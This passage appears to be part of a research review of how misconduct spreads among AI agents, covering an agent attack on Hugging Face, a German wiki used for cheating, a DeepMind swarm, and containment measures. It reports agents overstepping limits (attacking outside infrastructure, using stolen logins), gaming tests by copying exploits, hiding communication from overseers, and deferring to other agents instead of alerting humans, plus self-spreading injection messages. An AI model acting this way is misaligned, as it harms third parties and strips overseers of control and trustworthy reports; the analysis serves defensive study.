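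The accuracy of the classifications also depends on the model that made them. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it described other agents' conduct too favourably.

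### Deference and the training behind it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns that contributed to the attack. In its example, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, which left them open to manipulation.

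The agents' training may explain this. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks that practice as subagents under a coordinating agent made them more deferential. OpenAI also believes that agents began to improvise channels by generalising from this training, in which communicating with other agents is useful. In rare cases during training, agents without collaboration tools found other ways to collaborate.

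Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues that training subagents for a shared reward could make them deferential. A subagent that ignored its coordinator's instructions, or the tactics its teammates were already using, would usually be less effective, so training should remove those tendencies. The same pressure could make an agent more likely to comply with other agents' requests and copy their behaviour. This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements. Testing it would require giving the same requests from unfamiliar agents to two versions of a model that differ only in whether they had subagent training.

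### A board that came back

An earlier message board preceded the July one. According to OpenAI's timeline, it began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the software store asking whether any other agent had a file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. The messages continued until early July, when they helped to bring the store down. Staff rebuilt the store on 5 and 6 July, which wiped the messages, but the leaders handling the outage did not realise what the board was or why it mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again, this time in folder names.

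The new agents could not read the deleted messages, so exposure to the old board does not explain its return. Even if only one agent in 10,000 would ever start a board, the chance of at least one founder among 20,000 agents would be 86 percent. Agents also founded two boards independently in July, which suggests that founders were not especially rare.

Another explanation is training, which changes a model's weights. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI reports that training reinforced the use of improvised channels. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. The weights may therefore have retained what agents learned from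 one another in May, even after the messages were gone.

If so, harmful behaviour can spread between agents in a way that clearing contexts and deleting shared files does not prevent. The evidence is indirect, because OpenAI shows that the behaviour grew during training but not that the board caused it. Showing that would require a version of the model trained without access to the board.

Material left in the store had a more direct effect on 19 July, when agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code from earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the store. The later agents built on harm done by another model's agents, which did not have to be running at the time.

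Treating the rise and fall in the number of attackers as an epidemic curve would be misleading. Part of the rise came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. An R0 fitted to these numbers would partly reflect OpenAI's launch schedule, and the decline is not evidence that agents recovered.

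### Refusals and a veto

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR found that these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. It describes one agent that decided not to take part after recognising another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious. A second agent chose not to delete or restart the company's machines but kept using stolen login details.

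None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six, fewer than one in 200, in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A few instead raised their concerns on the message board, with the same group that was responsible for the misconduct.

The board did stop one harmful act. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent, probably one of the attackers, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent complied. Deference can therefore spread restraint as well as harm, although very few agents on this board had any restraint.

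### Eighteen thousand posts on a wiki

The agents that posted on the little-used German wiki were working on a different kind of task. Each had to look up answers online over several rounds, usually five. It had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for a later one. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so shared answers were very useful.

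From 24 May, agents used the wiki to store lists of useful links. On 16 June they began to message one another in large numbers, and over the next week they made about 13,000 edits, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their network restrictions. This fits OpenAI's account, in which unauthorised communication usually begins when one agent leaves a note in an outside system as a memory aid, and others find it and discover that other agents are using the system.

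The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is circumstantial but fairly strong. Many used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5 percent of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. The people who found the posts believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face.

A public record of this kind shows what agents wrote and in what order. In one case, an agent posted a trick for getting around the network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully. The second agent appears to have learned the trick from the post, but it might have known it already, falsely claimed success, or been the first agent under another name. The posts carry more than 3,700 names, and nothing ties each name to a single session.

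An investigator who could see the agents' reasoning could often settle such questions, as METR did with the mailboxes. Without it, nobody can tell whether an agent knew that posting broke the rules, or whether it would have cheated anyway. The wiki's logs record reads but don't identify the readers. OpenAI's web-fetching tool made about 381,000 requests to the site in June, more than 20 for each edit that agents are known to have made. But one agent can make many requests, and some of the requests may have been posts, because the agents had found a way to write through a tool meant for reading.

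An agent that read the wiki, recognised it as cheating and closed the page would have left no post. The record therefore shows only agents that took part, so an adoption rate calculated from the posts would be 100 percent whatever the true rate was.

The end of this episode, like the end of the July attack, provides little evidence about recovery. The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits in early July. Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI had first appeared on 21 June, so the company probably intervened.

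### A research swarm with whistleblowers

In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a swarm of 100 research agents working on 71 problems. An exploit spread among the agents through messages and a shared library. Fourteen agents cheated, and 24 acted as whistleblowers but could not stop the cheating.

The number of objectors is high compared with the attack on Hugging Face, where METR found hardly any agents that even considered alerting someone. The comparison is rough, because the agents in the two cases ran on different companies' models and did different work. The 14 agents that cheated make up 14 percent of the swarm, but this would be an adoption rate only if every other agent had come across the exploit and none of the 14 had found it independently.

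A warning may deter agents that haven't yet cheated, as it did in Vaid's teams, but it doesn't penalise those that have, so they may continue. Whistleblowers that can only post messages are like Fehr and Gächter's players when they could not fine each other. An exploit in a shared library also stays available until someone removes it.

Paglieri and colleagues argue for open, monitored channels combined with graduated sanctions, which start small and become heavier if violations continue. The other incidents strengthen the case for open channels. OpenAI's agents had no approved way to talk to one another, so they built hidden channels, where nobody outside could see the cheating or answer a concern. Sanctions are less certain to work, because it is unclear what an agent stands to lose.

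METR notes that message boards of this kind have also appeared in incidents with agents from companies other than OpenAI, and in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported agents coordinating across separate runs. Either several companies' training encourages this kind of coordination, or leaving a note for others is an obvious idea for an agent that is stuck. In either case, developers should expect new seeds even after they close a particular channel.

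### The agents missing from the records

The main cases differ in ways that affect how much they can reveal about contagion.

| | July message board | Wiki | DeepMind swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known step | Request for help with an impossible task | Lists of useful links | An exploit |
| Channel | Improvised, in a software store | Improvised, on a public website | Shared library and messages |
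| Agents in the record | Mostly those stuck on unsolved tasks | Only those that posted | Members of the swarm |
| Known resistance | One full refusal, one veto, no alerts to humans | Not visible | 24 whistleblowers |

The July board has the most detailed record and also the clearest selection effect. It is good evidence that methods, assignments and shared projects passed between agents, but much weaker evidence that the board made honest agents cheat.

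A count of the agents that learned of the harmful behaviour and declined to join would help most. Suppose 90 percent of the agents that stay on a board join an attack, but half of those that find the board leave at once. The adoption rate among all exposed agents would be 45 percent. The number that left is probably lost for the wiki but may be recoverable for the July board, since METR could determine when each agent first found the board, first posted and first took part in the attack.

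OpenAI's records might also supply a comparison group, because some agents started before the main board existed and others joined the same test later. If both groups had the same model, task and budget, the early group would show how much agents cheat in their first hours when there is no main board to find. The comparison would need to include all agents on those tasks, even those that never found the board, to avoid selection bias. It would also need to rule out influence from the earlier board and other channels.

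None of these records shows how common harmful behaviour is in ordinary use. The July agents worked with reduced safeguards on a hacking test, and many had tasks that nobody had ever solved. OpenAI has since measured how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software that customers get cut the rate by more than 99%. That result doesn't show how often agents misbehave on customers' own tasks, or how many others would follow if one did.

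## Tests of containment

The July attack ended only when many of the agents' runs stopped and Hugging Face shut out the rest. Milder measures could act earlier, by making the first instance of cheating less likely, hiding it from other agents, persuading them not to copy it, or removing the behaviour after they have copied it. Most tests of these measures examine one exposure at a time rather than spread through a population.

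### Preventing the first cheat

Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Nobody has yet tested whether this slows the spread of cheating.

Vaid's results give some reason to expect fewer seeds if hidden tests decided acceptance. Agents cheated more when they knew that passing the visible tests guaranteed acceptance, and when they saw honest teammates fail. With hidden tests, passing the visible ones would no longer be enough, and correct code could succeed.

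Whether hidden tests catch a cheat depends largely on which inputs they include. An agent can solve a problem properly and add one line that returns the wrong answer a faulty visible test expects. This code would pass any hidden tests that don't use the faulty test's input. To catch the cheat, the hidden tests would have to include that input with the right answer. The system would also have to ignore the faulty visible test, or honest code would still fail. Hidden tests should work better against the settings file and early exit that Hu and colleagues studied, because those tricks fake a pass without solving the problem.

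Hidden grading could also lead an agent stuck on a hard problem to look for the hidden tests, much as the July agents targeted the grading program. Operators would need to prevent agents from accessing those files.

### Closing the path between agents

Isolation lowers exposure. Wu and colleagues studied how well public testing set-ups isolate their agents by examining the launch settings in their audit of 14 deployments and running five small probes. They passed three markers from the container tool mini-SWE-agent, which runs coding agents. The isolation boundary was in a different place in other set-ups.

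| Set-up | What separated the runs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Own container, shared network | Three markers crossed |
| Harbor | Own container and own network | Request from the other run failed |
| Inspect | Network switched off in the container | Settings confirm this |
| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | Different file names, shared workspace | One attempt could overwrite another |
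| WebArena | Own browser session, shared website accounts | Possible channel, not probed |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | Fresh copy of the data for each trial | Two copies stayed independent |

Separate containers alone do not guarantee that runs are isolated from each other. Harbor and mini-SWE-agent both gave each run its own container, but only Harbor also gave each run its own network. A shared account or workspace can connect even runs that never overlap in time, because an agent can leave something there for an agent in a later run.

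In the mini-SWE-agent test, disabling the receiving container's network blocked the transfer but still let the container run code. This restriction barely limits a task that needs only local files, but an agent that has to install software or search the web cannot work without a network. The July agents communicated through the store from which they installed software, so giving each agent a separate network would not have stopped them if every network still reached that store. The operator would also have had to stop agents from writing to the store, or give each run its own copy.

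Wu and colleagues suggest testing the boundaries between runs by having one run write a newly generated string, then checking whether other runs, including later ones, can read it. This can reveal a path between runs before agents find it, but only if the tester thinks to check that path.

Completely isolated agents can't build on one another's work, but dividing agents into smaller groups keeps some of the benefit of sharing. Suppose 1,000 agents share one log, with the 2 percent base rate and 90 percent adoption rate from the earlier example. About 20 cheat on the first task, and nearly 90 percent of the others then copy them. If the same agents work in 100 separate teams of ten, most teams have no initial cheater to copy, and about 17 percent of all agents cheat.

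But isolating the teams would also stop a solution or a warning in one from reaching the other 99. Nobody has measured this loss for the set-ups in the audit, and Wu and colleagues list the effect on legitimate collaboration among the things that still need measuring. Strict isolation is the obvious choice for agents meant to work alone, as in most capability tests, but the better balance for teams depends on how much they gain from sharing.

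### A warning in the agents' instructions

An agent that has to keep a channel open can still refuse instructions that arrive through it. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to the standing instructions of the agents in their chains. In it, they explained that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, gave a simple way to recognise one ("If you are asked to do something and propagate it to the next agent"), and told the agents not to comply in that case. Although they used the first version a model produced, the paragraph stopped nearly all infection by the messages that asked for an action.

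They then tried to defeat the warning by breeding more than 150 new messages, over 15 generations, against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had it. The model rewriting the messages could read the failed conversations, which showed what the messages had to get around. No message spread beyond the first hop. The most successful one disguised its request as practical advice about memory wipes, but converted its first target only about 5 percent of the time.

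The warning lowered adoption and also helped affected agents recover. Some warned agents persuaded a carrier that its instructions contained a mind virus, and the carrier then rewrote those instructions. A detailed personality gave no such protection. One agent instructed to talk like a pirate installed the software that a message asked for and saved the message for the next agent.

These messages needed an explicit request to pass them on, because without one the agents soon stopped spreading them. A cheat in a shared record spreads without such a request because the software copies it automatically. A warning about ideas that come with a request to spread them would therefore probably do little in Vaid's experiments, though a differently worded one might help. Papadopoulos and colleagues also cannot rule out that a message could defeat the warning by first getting the agent to ignore its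 instructions.

The warning is likely to cause false alarms. A legitimate request to install a security update and tell the next agent to do the same fits the warning's description exactly. One warned agent, while refusing a real attack, acknowledged that it might have misread a genuine systems test. To judge the warning fairly, a developer would need to know how often warned agents refuse such legitimate requests.

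### Warnings from honest teammates

Honest teammates can also warn agents during the task. In the Vaid experiment described earlier, 54 of 84 agents that saw an unlabelled cheat went on to cheat, but only 18 of 84 did when one chat message named the faulty test and the rule. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents saw a record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 copied the cheat, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

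The content of the messages mattered. When the cheater used the same chat to recommend its method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, almost the same number as with no message. But the warnings combined two pieces of information, and Vaid did not test them separately. Some agents may have stopped because they learned that the test was faulty, and others because the message reminded them of the rule.

Warnings from a teammate largely failed to prevent cheating once the grader had accepted a cheat. Among agents that saw the same warning, 20 percent cheated when a teammate's cheat had no label, and 82 percent cheated when it was labelled "accepted". Vaid suggests that this is one reason the whistleblowers in Google DeepMind's swarm could not stop the cheating.

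A note in the record itself had little effect. When an honest agent explained above its own code why it had stopped, 78 of 84 agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note. Chat warnings also did little once a cheat had been accepted, so the label marking it as accepted probably explains more of this failure than the note's position does.

In the networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent when honest agents sent warnings and 30 percent when they stayed silent. Each figure comes from four networks, and agents in the same network influence one another, so the comparison is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent agents. Some agents also started cheating without copying others, and a warning about the faulty test could have prevented that too. The drop from 30 to 12 percent may therefore reflect both fewer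 agents starting to cheat on their own and fewer agents copying them.

A warning is very easy to send, but some agent has to send it. In Vaid's networks, the warnings came from planted agents, which made up a quarter of the total. In the July attack, hardly any agent considered alerting a human. The measured effect of a warning applies only to groups in which an honest agent notices the problem and says so before the grader approves the cheat.

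### False memories

Another approach, called "vaccination", is to give agents false memories of having safely handled a malicious message. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated group of agents working towards a shared goal. An attacker took over one agent and used it to send malicious instructions, which then passed from agent to agent. The study tested two kinds of vaccination and two versions of a general safety instruction.

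These measures reduced both the spread of the malicious instructions and the number that agents carried out. Vaid's results may explain why the false memories worked. An agent's own earlier cheating influenced it almost as strongly as a teammate's did, so a record of its own earlier refusal might make it more likely to refuse again.

But the defences tended to make the agents worse at collaborating. They may have worked partly by making agents less willing to act on any message, harmful or not. An experimenter could check this by sending vaccinated agents harmless requests in the same style as the malicious ones. If the agents refused both equally often, the vaccine would be working much like a restriction on messages between agents, with the same loss of useful work.

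### Reminding agents who they were

Chang and colleagues tried to stop competitive games from making agents more antisocial. They counted a trait, such as agreeableness, as one of an agent's core traits if the agent agreed with at least 85 percent of the questionnaire's statements for that trait before play began. Before each of the agent's turns, they added a message that repeated its original instructions and then told the agent that it adhered to a statement drawn from its core traits, for example that treating people with kindness and respect is important.

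They call this method steering with implicit traits, and they compared it with repeating the original instructions. The table shows how much the Machiavellianism score changed during the game, in percentage points.

| Model | No reminder, mixed players | Instructions repeated | Instructions and traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +1 | +2 | +1 |
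| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | +7 | −19 |

Original instructions tend to influence a model less as a conversation grows longer, but repeating them made the drift worse in DeepSeek and Llama and reversed Qwen's improvement. The instructions described the agent only as a competitive game player, so repeating them renewed the emphasis on competition. They did not mention the agreeable traits that the model had shown without being told to, so the reminders could not preserve those traits.

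The method worked better in some cases than in others. With the trait reminders, Llama's score for the belief that the ends justify the means still rose by 20 points, compared with 31 without them. The method also assumes that the agent starts out well-behaved, since an agent that scored above 85 percent for an antisocial trait could receive reminders of that trait.

The results probably overstate the protection, because Chang and colleagues drew the reminders from the same collection of statements they used to score the agents. An agent that has just read that it values kindness may give a kind answer to a similar question, regardless of how it would treat an opponent. Qwen's score fell well below its starting point, which suggests the reminders did more than preserve the original traits. A fairer test would score the agents on choices that the reminders do not mention.

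The method needs no access to a model's weights, so a company could use it with a rented model. Using it requires running the questionnaire and processing a longer context at every turn. It is unknown whether the method would help against cheating that agents copy from others. Vaid's agents already had the relevant rule in their instructions but followed the accepted example instead.

Wu and colleagues propose a different safeguard for agents that take over unfinished work. The new agent would need fresh permission for any action with serious consequences, whatever the previous agent had planned. This addresses the pending tool calls that their agents often completed. They also propose training models on examples of harmful plans inherited from other agents, but they have not tested either proposal.

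### Withdrawing approval

A cheat that has already entered the record may keep spreading even after someone catches it. Vaid tested this by adding a line to the record beneath an accepted cheat, announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the agent responsible had been penalised. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, with 168 agents in each condition.

In a separate experiment with the same model, 64 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label. The audit therefore seems to have removed most of the extra influence a cheat gains from being accepted, but not the influence of the working code. The line also reported both the reversal and a penalty. Learning that a teammate had been penalized for cheating might deter an agent even without the reversal, much as the threat of fines did in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

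A reviewer can refuse to accept a cheat. Vaid had an AI reviewer, running the same model as the other agents, decide whether to accept each submission. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. For each cheat, another agent then saw the cheat and the reviewer's decision in the record, and 59 of these 172 agents cheated.

The reviewer was excellent at detecting cheating. If it checked the final product, almost no cheating code would get through. But about a third of the agents that saw the rejected code used its method anyway, so the behaviour could still spread among them and reappear wherever no reviewer checks the work. Each cheating agent would also waste an attempt it could have used to do honest work or report the fault.

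Vaid names a next step for future research, which is to delete rejected cheats from the record. Deletion should remove the example as well as the approval. It could also hide useful evidence from honest agents, which cannot warn their teammates about a cheat they have never seen. An operator could keep the deleted work in a separate log that only the reviewer and human staff can read.

### Clearing agents that are already affected

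Deleting a record does not help if agents have already copied it into their own memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once a mind virus has reached a large part of a network, an operator would have to reset most of the infected agents at once. If each carrier converts two others on average and the operator resets 90 out of 100, the remaining ten lead to 20 new carriers, then 40, then 80, so the problem is almost as large as before after three generations. Giving agents the warning when they are reset would prevent this, because they could not easily catch the idea again.

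Removing the source is enough to stop the spread if affected agents rarely convert others. The same researchers searched roughly 700,000 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found attempts to start a self-spreading message in about 2,000 of them. The most prominent was an invitation to post in a particular forum and to copy the invitation into all later posts. Seven accounts, probably run by one person, made most of the posts. A few other agents obeyed, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did.

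Ma and colleagues designed a defence that detects and clears infections in individual agents, and tested it against the kind of infectious picture used in Agent Smith. Before talking to other agents, each agent simulates several future conversations with itself, using a different persona in each. An infected agent keeps choosing the harmful picture from its album and gives similar replies in every persona, whereas a healthy agent varies both. The defence treats an agent as infected if both its pictures and its replies vary less than they do in a healthy population.

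The defence then has to remove the harmful picture. If the agent's simulated behaviour has changed sharply since the previous check, the infection is probably recent, and the defence restores an earlier version of the album. If the agent has behaved badly for some time, the defence splits the album in half, tests each half, and keeps dividing the suspicious part until it finds the picture. In an album of ten, this takes at most four splits. With the defence, the largest share of agents ever infected fell from over 95 percent to below 5.47 percent.

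This result is impressive because the picture spreads so readily. By Agent Smith's threshold, such a picture would die out only if carriers lost it in about half of all rounds, so a defence that occasionally cleared an album would have little effect.

Earlier defences used a harmless picture designed to spread even faster than the harmful one. Ma and colleagues show that if the harmless picture displaces the harmful one, nearly every agent chooses the same picture and their conversations lose their variety. The new method kept variety close to normal by deleting only the harmful picture. It needs no training, but the agents have to hold many simulated conversations in addition to the real ones.

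The defence might miss infected agents like those in some Agent Smith runs, which passed the picture on but produced little harmful text. It requires both signs of infection, so it would count these agents as healthy if their replies had become varied again. It would also need a different signal for copied code, since honest agents solving the same problem often write similar programs.

Agents that store malicious content in memory can act on it long after the danger seems to have passed. The news site Techno-Science describes an experiment that ran eight virtual worlds of ten agents each for 16 days. The researchers hid malicious instructions in content the agents read, spread false information and exposed agents' private memories to others. No world withstood all three attacks. In one world, agents had stored a malicious web address in memory, and one of them used it again about 46 hours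 later.

Some agents in these worlds recognised the malicious content and warned their neighbours but then kept interacting with it themselves, so an agent that gives a warning is not necessarily immune. The delayed visit is a single case, and the account gives no rate for such relapses, but a check made soon after the attack would have missed it. Clearing or auditing memory may not be enough to end harmful behaviour. The researchers suggest longer tests and better separation between agents' memories and tools.

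### Protecting one agent and stopping an outbreak

These results mostly show how a measure changes the behaviour of agents that see one example. To predict whether it would stop an outbreak, a developer also needs to know R0 without the measure. Vaid's first warning cut cheating by two thirds, from 54 agents to 18. If it cuts every adoption rate by that much, R0 also falls by two thirds. In that case, the warning alone can contain the spread only if R0 was below 3. The same limit would apply if two thirds of the agents were immune.

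The table applies this calculation to Vaid's other measures.

| Measure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it | Contains spread if R0 was below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning, unlabelled cheat | 64% | 21% | 3.0 |
| One warning, record of six teammates | 76% | 15% | 5.1 |
| Two warnings, record of six teammates | 76% | 2.5% | 30 |
| Audit reversal of an accepted cheat | 96% | 68% | 1.4 |
| One warning, accepted cheat | about 96% | 82% | 1.2 |

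The figure for two warnings is based on only two agents that cheated, so the true limit could plausibly be from about 9 to 100. The starting rate in the last row comes from Vaid's other experiments on accepted cheats.

The calculation assumes that the measure reaches every agent in time and works as well on the hundredth agent as on the first. It also assumes that affected agents expose as many others, and stay affected for as long, as they would without the measure. If agents respond to the size of a majority rather than to single examples, R0 is the wrong quantity to compare. If 6 percent of agents would have cheated without seeing an example, whether or not they were warned, the first warning cut copying from 58 to about 16 percent, which raises that warning's limit from 3 to about 3.8.

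A measure can stop an outbreak while leaving individual agents poorly protected. With the first warning, about one exposed agent in five still cheats. If R0 was 2, the warning lowers it to 0.67, and the chains die out after an average of three cases per seed, including the seed itself.

The warning can also protect agents from a single exposure without stopping an outbreak. If R0 was 6, the same warning lowers it only to 2, so the behaviour can keep spreading and each agent meets it more often. If exposures act independently, an agent with a 21 percent chance of copying the behaviour at each one has about a 91 percent chance of copying it at least once in ten, so the protection measured in a test with one example would almost disappear.

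Stopping transmission does not always prevent harm by the agent that receives the message. In rare cases, warned agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests carried out the requested action but refused to pass the message on. The reproduction number in such a case is zero, but if the message asks the agent to delete a user's files, the user still loses them.

Measures that are each too weak to contain harmful behaviour can contain it together. If R0 is 5, a warning that cuts adoption by two thirds brings it to 1.7. Also halving the number of agents that each affected agent can reach lowers it to 0.83, below the 1 needed to sustain the spread. This assumes that the two effects multiply, which they would not if closing channels also kept honest agents from warning their teammates. An operator who closes some channels should therefore keep a separate one open for warnings.
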